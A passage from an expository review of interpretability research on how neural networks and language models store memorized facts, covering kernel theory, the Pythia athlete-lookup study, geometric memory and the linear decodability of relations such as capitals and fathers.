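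A linear classifier on the raw inputs can't both learn the rule and memorize the facts well. Even if it found the secret vector exactly, it would get half of the coin flips wrong, since they have nothing to do with the rule. Reducing the regularization lets it fit more of the facts but moves its weights further from the secret vector, and no setting makes both errors reasonably low.

The remedy is to transform the inputs first. In random feature regression, p neurons with fixed random weights process the input, and training adjusts only a linear readout of their outputs. With more neurons, the learner gets better at both jobs at once, and it can recall every fact only if p is large enough relative to d. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the method becomes kernel regression, which compares a new input with every training input and adds up the results with learned weights. A kernel is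 the function that does the comparing. For this problem, all the kernels that Farné and colleagues consider behave like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the normalized dot product of the two inputs and the two μ's depend on the neurons' activation function.

The first term is linear, so its contributions from all the training inputs add up to a single dot product with the new input, which can approximate the rule. The second term is a memory for individual inputs. As in the MLP memories described earlier, raising overlaps to a power makes the overlaps between unrelated inputs negligible, so the learner can correct the label of one stored input while barely affecting any other input.

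The ratio μ₁/μ⋆ sets the balance between rule and facts. Any kernel with a nonzero μ⋆ can recall every fact if regularization is close to zero. For a squared-error loss, one ratio also gives the lowest error on the rule that any kernel in the family can reach:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The best ratio of the linear part to the nonlinear part is about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half are, so the nonlinear part should be larger when there are more facts. At a higher ratio, the learner can reach the same error on the rule only with regularization that makes it forget some facts, while at a lower ratio it recalls the facts but learns the rule less well. The ratio is 1.66 for ReLU neurons and 3.25 for neurons with the smoother erf function, and in the calculations erf learners could not combine good recall with good generalization. For the hinge loss, another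 common training objective, no single kernel is best at both recalling facts and learning the rule.

Even the best kernel learns the rule slowly. With a squared-error loss, halving the error eventually takes four times as many examples, while an ideal learner that didn't have to recall the facts would need only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate and still recall the facts.

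In this theory, the linear part of the kernel learns the rule and the nonlinear part stores the facts, but this gives premise 4 little support. The rule is linear in the input only because the model defines it that way, and a more complicated rule would also need the nonlinear part. "Nonlinear" here describes the step from the input to the neurons' outputs, and the learner reads both the rule and the facts from those outputs with a single dot product.

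Farné and colleagues then tested networks that learn their own features. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on 6,144 photographs, labeling cats +1 and dogs −1 and giving each of the 1,228 cars a random label. They then froze the network, removed its output layer and fitted new linear readouts with different amounts of regularization. The readout that did best on new photographs of cats and dogs still returned the random label of every car.

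They fitted and tested this readout on the same cars. That normally shows little about a network, but this frozen network produces only 432 features. By Cover's theorem, a linear readout of 432 features plus a constant can fit fewer than one in 10²⁰ possible labelings of 1,228 images, and this readout also had to classify the cats and dogs. Training must therefore have arranged the cars' hidden states according to their random labels. Consistent with this, even an unregularized readout of the untrained network's features could not fit all the random labels. A residual network with only 256 features gave the same result after training.

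A shallower network shows why the number of features matters. Its two layers produce 14,204 features, more than twice the number of images, so an unregularized readout can memorize the random labels even before the network is trained. But when Farné and colleagues chose the regularization that worked best on new cats and dogs, the readout missed a substantial share of the cars' labels with the untrained features, though it missed fewer with the trained ones.

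## How a network turns a name into a readable attribute

The image classifiers trained on random labels made those labels linearly readable only in their late layers. Similarly, neither of the two tokens in "Michael Jordan" determines a sport on its own, but after a language model has processed them for a few layers, a linear probe can read "basketball" from the hidden state.

### Four names that defeat a sum

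Suppose that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while an imaginary Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball. Suppose the hidden state at the surname is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. A linear probe's score for the full name is then the first name's score plus the surname's. If Michael scores 2, Tim 1, Jordan 1 and Duncan 2, both basketball players get 3. But Michael Duncan gets 4 and Tim Jordan gets 2, so no threshold separates the two sports.

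Other scores fail too, however many entries the vectors have. The two basketball players' names together contain each of the four tokens once, and so do the two baseball players' names. Therefore

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

So no threshold can have both basketball players above it and both baseball players below it, for the same reason as in the opening section's example with equal entries.

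One MLP layer solves the problem. Let each token's name stand for 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. One neuron computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) and another computes ReLU(Tim + Duncan − 1).

| Name | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's second matrix multiplies each neuron's output by the same "basketball" direction and adds the results to the hidden state. A probe along that direction, with a threshold of 0.5, now gets all four names right.

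Before this layer, the hidden state identified the person but didn't contain the sport, because the association was still in the layer's weights. So if a linear probe fails at that point, its failure isn't evidence that the hidden state encodes the sport nonlinearly.

### The athlete study

In its 2023 study of athletes, the Google DeepMind team traced this change in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. Each prompt had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and followed an example about golf. The example improved the model's performance without favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three possible answers. The team chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, and acknowledges that this filter may have let in some lucky guesses.

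In layers 0 and 1, attention copies the first name to the surname's token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, then look up the sport. An attention head in layer 16 copies the sport from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to make its prediction.

The team built a linear probe without any training by combining this head's weights with the output vectors for the three sports. The probe classified 98% of the athletes correctly. When they applied it to earlier layers, its accuracy rose from a low level after layer 1 to about 90% by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8.

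It did almost as well when the prompt was only the athlete's name. Pythia evidently retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name, even if the text has nothing to do with sport. Someone can therefore probe for such a fact without asking the model about it, as long as they probe the right token.

For two-token names, the team could replace everything before the lookup with a sum of two vectors, one for each token. This simplified model still named the right sport 86% of the time, so the argument about the four names applies to the lookup's actual input. But a linear probe trained on these sums got about 50% of held-out athletes right, compared with 33% for guessing. Some names probably contain a token so distinctive that its vector alone indicates the sport. The lookup matters most for athletes whose names are made of common parts.

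### Hash and lookup

The team then tried to explain how the five MLP layers perform the lookup. In the simplest hypothesis they tested, each neuron recognizes a set of athletes directly from the name tokens and promotes every fact the model knows about them. The hand-built network of six neurons in the opening section works in much this way. Google DeepMind found three results that contradict it:

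- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers made the model significantly worse, so later layers must use the results of earlier ones.
- The team switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another, although a neuron that recognizes the man should matter for all nine.
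- Most of the neurons' response to the full name, beyond what its two parts explain, came from earlier layers.

For the third result, the team took a neuron's average activation in four cases and calculated

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (another first name with Jordan) − (Michael with another surname) + (neither name)

The excess is 0 for any sum of token scores and 1 for a neuron that is active only when both names are present. In the median case, the neurons that directly feed the layer-16 head produced only about 23% of the total excess, and the rest was already in their inputs.

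This led the team to a second hypothesis, hash and lookup. A hash function gives each input an output that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. In this hypothesis, the first few MLP layers give each full name a vector nearly at right angles to those of all other names, including names that share a token, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Smith. This separation is useful because a shared first name is little evidence of a shared sport. Later layers then map these vectors to sports. The input weights of a "basketball neuron" can be the sum of the vectors of all basketball players, so that it responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but hardly at all to Tim Jordan. With the raw sums, any neuron that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the swapped names, Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan.

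Two findings refute the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the hashing layers contain no knowledge of real athletes. First, the accuracy of a probe tested on held-out athletes rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Under the strict form, it should have been no better than on the raw tokens until the lookup began, then improved abruptly. Second, the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same tokens, whereas a pure hash would treat them alike.

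The evidence better fits a looser form, in which the early layers hash names and also begin to retrieve the sport. The team used the equation for the four names to measure hashing. If a layer is linear, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan equals its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these two averages and divided it by the distance they got when they replaced the swapped names with random unknown ones. The result is 0 for a linear layer and close to 1 for a perfect hash.

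Most of the MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. Training had therefore made the layers better at breaking up the sums. The score for the hidden state, which also includes the output of earlier layers, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. As nonlinear processing of the name increased over these layers, the sport also became easier to read with a linear probe.

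The team found the looser form very hard to falsify. To test whether the lookup relied on information unique to each athlete, they removed from each athlete's hidden state everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' states. Some signal about baseball survived, but the team later realized that a signal shared by all baseball players could also survive, because noise in the individual states makes the removal incomplete.

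A few neurons did have a recognizable role. One in layer 5 was more active for baseball players than for others, with an AUROC of 0.89, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal that earlier layers had already written. When the team removed that signal from its input, the AUROC was still 0.83, so the neuron also did some of the lookup. It also responded to some text unrelated to baseball, including "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

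The sport thus ends up as a direction that later layers read linearly, but most of the computation that puts it there remains unexplained. One reason is that with 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, many different explanations fit the same data. In a real language model, the same neurons also serve many other purposes.

### Writing the weights by hand

A more recent challenge on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, avoids these complications. Two researchers trained a small network with a single layer of ReLU neurons to memorize random labels for random pairs of tokens. As in the athlete study, the network adds together one vector for each token, and no rule predicts the label of an unseen pair. The challenge is to write down weights that store as many facts as the trained network does, using any explicit algorithm except gradient descent or another general-purpose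 optimizer. Anyone who understood how trained networks store facts should be able to do this.

The researchers' own hand-written design gives each label a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets of other labels. The input weights keep all of a label's neurons inactive when that label is correct, and each active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active. When 90% of the answers had to be right, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as networks with these weights, but the number of facts grew with network size at almost the same rate for both. Training only the output weights, which is a linear classification problem, reduced the gap to 3.5 times. When every answer had to be right, the fully hand-written version fell further behind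 trained networks as the networks grew.

The construction by Dugan and colleagues did better than both versions in preliminary tests but still fell well short of training. One of the two researchers has since reported a lot of success with AI agents working on the challenge, so the factor of 9.7, which comes from a first attempt, may already be out of date. Even if hand-written weights could store as many facts as trained ones, that would not show how trained networks store them. The hand-written weights mark the right label with inactive neurons, whereas the trained networks seem to use patterns of active ones. Researchers can therefore predict how many facts such a network will hold much better than they can describe how its weights store them.

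Another hand-written solution in the same post shows that an answer can win at the output and still escape a simple probe. It has one neuron for each possible first token, plus one that is always on. For a given pair, only the first token's neuron is active, and its output is the number of the correct label plus one. If the label is 5, the neuron outputs a = 6. The output matrix can give each label n the score

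(n + 1) × a − (n + 1)²/2

which is highest when n + 1 equals a, so the network always picks the right label. But, as with the labels packed into the digits of one number, a linear probe can only apply a threshold, so a probe for "is the label 5?" fails if the same first token also occurs with labels lower and higher than 5. A probe that compares the scores of all labels would succeed. The researchers doubt that training would produce this solution, which stores every possible pair but needs more neurons than there are input tokens.

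### Lookup tables and maps

Both the athlete study and the challenge treat memorization as lookup. A token's vector serves as a key with no meaning of its own, and the facts are in the weights that process it. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe an alternative they call geometric memory, in which training arranges the vectors themselves to reflect how the facts fit together. If e_u and e_v are the vectors, or embeddings, of two items, the simplest versions of the two memories give the pair these scores:

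lookup: e_u · (W e_v)

geometric: e_u · e_v

In the first, W is a sum of outer products, as in a linear associative memory, and the embeddings can be random. The second has no W, so related items must have similar embeddings. Two items that never occurred together in training can then also score highly if a chain of other items connects them.

To tell the two apart, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on a map in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central point. Each network learned every link in both directions. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the path's first point when given its end point. They then tested it on the remaining paths, whose end points it had never seen paired with their first points.

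With a lookup memory, the network would have to trace the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links, before answering. Training gives no feedback on the intermediate steps, so the difficulty of learning this should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yet on maps of up to 50,000 points, transformers and networks of another design called Mamba scored well above chance on unseen paths, sometimes reaching 100% accuracy. The networks failed in a separate experiment where the embeddings were frozen at random values.

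The network succeeded because training gave points on the same path similar embeddings, which turns a search of up to ten steps into a single comparison. Suppose the points on one path have embeddings near (1, 0) and those on another near (0, 1). An end point at (0.9, 0.1) then has a dot product of 0.9 with the first point on its own path, at (1, 0), and 0.1 with the first point on the other path, at (0, 1), so the network can pick the right path without retracing it.

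The same arrangement appeared when the networks learned only the individual links, so the path-finding exercise didn't cause it. A shortage of capacity didn't cause it either, since the small networks could also store their maps as lookup tables when the experimenters froze the embeddings. Lookup tables were even easier to learn. On a tiny map, one formed within two steps of training, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The geometric arrangement also doesn't generally save space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace part of the effect to how simpler two-layer networks tend to favour the broad structure of a map, but they leave open why transformers end up with a geometric memory.

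These results weaken premise 4, the claim that training stores memorized items nonlinearly. Each link on the map is an arbitrary fact, yet after the network memorized the links, a dot product could read out which path a point is on, even though no single link contains that information. The same might happen with athletes. Two basketball players are connected through their sport, so a geometric memory would tend to place them near each other, which would make the sport linearly readable. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence comes from artificial maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric memories to be less exact than lookup tables and to suggest some associations that aren't real.

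### Facts as sums of attributes

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tested a geometric memory on random facts. Their small transformer learned facts about 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation. For every relation, each subject was randomly matched one-to-one with an attribute from a shared pool of 4,096, so one subject's attributes don't help in guessing another's.

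In one theoretical construction, a subject's embedding is the sum of the vectors for its attributes, one for each relation, and a small MLP selects the attribute that answers the question. A simplified version uses two entries for birthplace, (1, 0) for London and (0, 1) for Paris, and two for occupation, (1, 0) for physicist and (0, 1) for painter. A physicist from London has the embedding (1, 0, 1, 0). If the question is about occupation, the relation's token subtracts 1 from both birthplace entries, giving (0, −1, 1, 0). The ReLU turns this into (0, 0, 1, 0), which leaves only "physicist". The MLP applies the same rule to every subject and stores no facts about any of them.

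Each embedding needs a number of entries proportional to R log N, where N is the number of subjects and R is the number of relations. The MLP's width grows at the same rate, so the MLP can also be small. The facts are stored in the table of embeddings instead of the MLP, and the total number of weights is still similar to that of a lookup memory.

Gradient descent found solutions of this kind. With trainable embeddings, 128 entries were enough to memorize all the facts for any number of relations tested. With embeddings frozen at random values, memorizing 16 relations took at least 512 entries. Ravfogel and colleagues then fitted a linear map for each relation to predict subjects' attributes from their embeddings, and tested it on held-out subjects. Where the network had enough capacity, the maps were almost perfect with trainable embeddings and no better than chance with frozen ones. In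 the networks with frozen embeddings, linear maps did moderately well on later hidden states.

This is unusually direct evidence on whether memorized facts are linearly readable. The facts were random, so the maps could not have relied on clues, and the probe could not have memorized the answers for held-out subjects. Both kinds of network could recall the facts perfectly, given enough dimensions. They differed in whether training could store the facts in the subjects' embeddings or only in later weights.

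A further experiment confirmed that the facts were in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, drew a new set of random facts and used the fitted linear maps to calculate embeddings that would encode them. The old MLP recalled a substantial share of the new facts without further training. By contrast, Dugan and colleagues had changed the facts a one-layer transformer recalled by replacing its whole MLP. A network's facts can evidently be in its embeddings or its MLP, depending on its design and on which parts training can change.

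The sums also affect which errors the network makes when there are too few dimensions. In networks with 16 relations and only 24 to 48 entries per embedding, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, as if the network had output a person's birthplace instead of their occupation. Random errors would be of this kind 0.37% of the time. At similar accuracy, the share was 84% in a network with trainable embeddings but 39% in one with frozen embeddings. Interference between a subject's attributes therefore limits this memory, as premise 2 implies, but it limits the network's own recall, and the network doesn't avoid it by switching to a nonlinear code.

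To answer questions that combine several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", in one pass with a small MLP, the construction would have to store the answer to every combination in the subject's embedding. The embedding's size would then grow roughly as R^k for k relations in a row. A model can avoid this by writing out the intermediate answer and then looking up that person's embedding. A fact that follows from two memorized facts may therefore have no direction of its own in the subject's hidden state, even if both memorized facts do.

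In a real language model, most names span several tokens, so no single token's embedding can hold everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the sum of attributes may form in intermediate layers. This would fit the athlete study, where the early MLPs combine the name's tokens into a state, and a later attention head extracts the athlete's sport from it. Lookup and geometry would then be successive stages of the same process.

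To test this, they trained linear probes on hidden states at the last token of a subject's name in five language models. For each relation, the probe had to predict the output vector of the answer's first token for subjects it had not seen. One test used facts the models could already recall, drawn from T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first among the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was already above chance at the input embeddings and peaked about three-quarters of the way through the network. Some of these facts, unlike the random ones, can be guessed from the subject's name, which may explain part of the probes' success. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that they tested the selection mechanism by intervention only in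 the small transformers, so the evidence from language models is correlational.

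## Which known facts can be decoded linearly from language models

The probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on Wikipedia facts gave the right answer about half the time on average across several relations. A linear map from the subject's hidden state predicts the model's answer almost every time for some relations but almost never for others, even when the model answers correctly. These failures could mean that language models store some memorized facts in a nonlinear form, but they have several other possible causes.

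### One map for each relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) builds on an older idea, the linear relational embedding, which represents a relation such as "plays the instrument" by a matrix and a constant vector. Multiplying any subject's vector by the matrix and adding the constant vector should give the vector for the right object, which is "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "tuba" for Carol Jantsch.

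The subject's vector s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, in some intermediate layer. The object's vector o is the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes o from s through a complicated function F, so o = F(s).

Hernandez and colleagues approximated F by its slope. If s and o were single numbers, and raising s from 2 to 2.1 raised o from 5 to 5.3, the slope would be 3, and the line 5 + 3(s − 2) would predict o for other values of s. For vectors, the slope is a matrix, the Jacobian, which records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. A slope measured at one subject may not suit the others, so they averaged over eight subjects of the same relation:

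W = average of J_i

b = average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here J_i is the Jacobian at subject i, and the factor β corrects for the averaged slope being too shallow. In four relations they checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as W predicted. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

The map is derived from the model's own computation rather than trained on correct answers, so it has little opportunity to memorize facts itself. An ordinary linear regression trained on eight examples did worse.

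They evaluated the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same most likely next token. Causality measures whether the map can also be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, the experimenters compute

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the final hidden state for an actual guitarist, such as Cat Stevens. They add Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis and count a success if the model then predicts "guitar". In practice they use an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect, since an exact one would amplify noise.

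### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, using only the facts the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the linear map agreed with the model for most subjects. Some of the highest scores in GPT-J were for grammar, with 98% faithfulness for comparatives ("big", "bigger") and 95% for past tenses. The lowest was for the chief executives of companies, at 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. Using other layers and other sets of eight examples didn't help. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model computes these answers in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

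Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. Even for chief executives, whose names the linear map could rarely decode, editing the company's hidden state produced the intended name 31% of the time. Some linear directions in the state therefore influence the answer.

So far this fits the hypothesis that memorized facts are harder to read, because grammatical patterns generalize and the names of executives don't. The comparison is less convincing among facts that are all memorized. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement in a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. Eight of their relations pair each subject with an answer of its own, so knowing the other pairs is little help:

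| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 87.5% |
| Lead singer's band | 21 | 64% | 86% |
| Superhero's real identity | 100 | 44% | 50% |
| Pokémon's next evolution | 44 | 15% | 32% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 7% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 7.5% |
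| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 5% |

A model has to memorize both capitals and people's fathers, so memorization alone can't explain why one relation scores over 80 points higher than the other.

The OLMo figures are probably too high for the smallest relations because they cover every subject in the dataset, including the eight used as examples in the prompt and the eight used to build the map. Together these make up 16 of the 24 countries. The figures also count agreement with the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. The GPT-J figures have neither problem and show the same contrast between capitals and fathers.

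### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest faithfulness have people or companies as answers. They suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly in a single layer. In the table, faithfulness does tend to fall as the number of answers rises.

The theory of linear access makes this explanation doubtful, because each person has only one father and the space needed to represent mutually exclusive items grows only with the logarithm of their number. The number of answers is also related to how well known the subjects are. A list of 24 countries can be limited to famous ones, while a list of nearly a thousand people includes many obscure ones. We can't separate the two effects using the table.

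When a relation has few possible answers, a linear map can score well without using the subject. For example, if most athletes in a dataset play one of two sports, a map that ignores the athlete will often be right. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by fitting maps for 28 relations in four models. The maps agreed with the model 53% to 56% of the time on average, while always giving the relation's most common answer would have achieved 20%. So the maps do use some information about the subject, but part of their score comes from favoring common answers.

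Rohweder and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.36) between faithfulness and the average number of subjects that share an answer. This average explains the extremes better than the middle. The gender of a first name and the continent of a landmark decode better than their other properties would suggest, because the map has only a handful of possible answers.

### Misleading first tokens

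These studies count an answer as correct if its first token is correct, which can make a relation look easier to decode than it is. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo-3-7B answers "University" when asked where they studied. A map that also returns "University" is counted as correct for those people without identifying any university. Rohweder and colleagues initially measured 100% faithfulness for US presidents' birth and election years, but the model's tokenizer put a separate space before each year, and both the map and the model were predicting only that space. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

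Scoring only the first token of an answer can also inflate the results for rules. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that a linear map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives. They attribute this to the fact that many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective, so a map that roughly copies its input does well. The high scores for grammar in GPT-J may therefore be partly due to copying, which weakens the contrast between rules and facts.

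Shared first tokens should raise the scores for parents, so they can't explain why those scores are low. The 968 fathers in the dataset begin with only 400 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a map sometimes gets credit for a wrong name that starts with the same token as the right one. Even so, the score for fathers is only 7%.

### How often the training text mentions a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact occur together in a model's training text. They took factual relations from the same dataset and compared each relation's average count with the quality of its linear map. They measured quality by causality, because faithfulness can be high even when a model gives the same answer to everything, as partly trained models often do.

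The correlation was 0.82 for how often the subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 90% once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models this held both early and at the end of training, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than when in training they happen. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish that.

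These results suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, that *rarely mentioned* facts are harder to read linearly. This is close to premise 3, that rarely used items aren't useful enough to justify a linear representation. But Merullo and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect. Testing for a causal effect would have required training new models on texts that mention the same facts more or less often, which was too expensive.

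Rohweder and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing the capitals of 22 countries. OLMo-3-7B named every capital correctly. The map found seven of the nine capitals in the original dataset but only five of the 13 they added, whose countries appear less often in text. Both groups involve the same relation and kind of answer, and both have to be memorized, so this is better evidence for an effect of frequency than a comparison of capitals with fathers, though the numbers are small. Some of the map's errors look like more familiar associations, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

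The relation between a star and its constellation seems to fit the original hypothesis particularly well. Given five examples, OLMo-7B got 84% of these facts right, although star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Causality was just 44%. The model can evidently recall these rare facts, but it doesn't seem to represent them linearly.

The result for stars may reflect their names rather than how the model stores memorized facts. In the star name "rho01 Cnc", for example, "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model can name the constellation by expanding the abbreviation, without having memorized anything about the star. The same letters also stand for computer numerical control, a way of running machine tools. When Rohweder and colleagues applied a linear readout to the hidden state at the end of this name, the top tokens included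 "machining" and "manufacturing". The map may fail here because the hidden state at that token represents machining instead of the constellation.

### Properties that many questions share

Christ and colleagues tested what the maps extract by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found groups of interchangeable maps, whereas a map that represented one particular relation should fail on the others. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait reached about 65% faithfulness on one another's subjects. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character trait map did. Maps whose answers are countries formed another group.

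Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as "country", from any subject. The resulting overlap between maps helps to explain why they could compress them so much. A shared network with fewer than one million numbers produced more faithful maps than the 47 originals, which contain about 788 million. A shared network for an extended set of 79 relations was right 42% of the time on subjects it hadn't seen in training, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

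Rohweder and colleagues found that the two parts of an individual map have similarly distinct roles. In the formula βWs + b, the term βWs depends on the subject, while b is constant. In the experiment with 22 countries, all of which have a capital that isn't their largest city, the capital map produced 12 correct capitals. It still produced 12 when they replaced its βWs term with the one from the largest-city map. Using b alone produced none. The βWs term seems to bring out what the model associates with the country, while b seems to select the kind of answer.

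This helps explain the difference between relations. Many questions depend on which country a person or landmark belongs to, so it is useful for a model to keep that property readable. Hardly any depend on the name of someone's father, except those that ask for it directly. On this account, whether a property is linear depends on how useful it is to the model, even if the model had to memorize it for each subject.

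High faithfulness can also reflect general knowledge about a relation instead of stored facts. Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented subjects, such as the country of the nonexistent "Tedoso Hall". The models should have declined to answer, but they often made something up. They did so more often for more linear relations (correlations between 0.58 and 0.84). In these relations, wrong answers about real subjects were also more likely to be of the right type. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible answer even when there is no fact to retrieve, though their evidence is only correlational. When such a map is used as a probe, a fluent, specific answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact.

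### What a subject brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation decodes well when its answer is salient, meaning that the subject alone evokes it. To test this, they built a linear readout called the entity lens. Like the maps, it averages Jacobians over eight reference subjects. But it uses the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" for every relation, so it contains no information specific to capitals, fathers or any other relation.

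They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Adjusting for the number of subjects per answer and for how common the answer's first token is raised the correlation to 0.78. The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69.

On the same relations, the number of training documents that mention subject and object together correlated at only 0.46 with faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues found 0.82, but they predicted causality and studied an earlier OLMo model, so the two results don't contradict each other. The frequency and salience explanations also overlap, because frequent mention can make an answer salient.

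To check this without the lens, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the answer appeared. A city's country came up 96% of the time, a country's capital 29% and a person's father 11%. Answers tended to appear more often for relations where the lens ranked the correct answer in its top five.

Salience predicts much less about individual facts. Within a single relation, the correlation between how well the lens ranked the answer and how well the map ranked it had a median of 0.24 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that the lens can return words that fit a different person. For the actor Barry Sobel, it returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The average for a relation is therefore not a reliable guide to any particular fact within it.

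### What a failed map leaves open

When a linear map fails on a fact the model can recall, the hidden state may contain the fact in a nonlinear form, as Hernandez and colleagues suppose. Alternatively, the state may not contain the fact because the model retrieves it later. For example, the model might retrieve the name of a person's father only at the end of the prompt, after combining the person's name with the question. Comparing trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same states would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the studies of these maps did so.

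The state may also contain the fact linearly in a way that eight examples can't reveal. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues reported no linear map from the subject's state to the answer's output vector. Using more examples and a different training objective, Ravfogel and colleagues found one in all five models they tested. Their measure was the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Each score averages several relations, so it doesn't show whether a person's father can be decoded linearly.

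Whether a fact can be decoded linearly also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, the sport an athlete plays was readable from layer 7 to layer 17, but faithfulness dropped sharply after that. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport followed the name directly, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suggest that late layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which uses a different kind of linear probe, likewise found that surface features become linear in early layers and more abstract properties in middle ones.

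### Answers a model knows but does not give

Linear readouts sometimes recover facts that are missing from a model's output. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that, for example, stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct only 2% of the time. The linear map for the relation, applied to the model's representation of the subject at its last mention, ranked the correct answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

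Something similar happens in multiple-choice tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found signals for both the correct answer and the model's own choice in the hidden states, and the two diverged. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate.

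In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge of facts that models fail to produce even when nobody misleads them. They used about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to mark them right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

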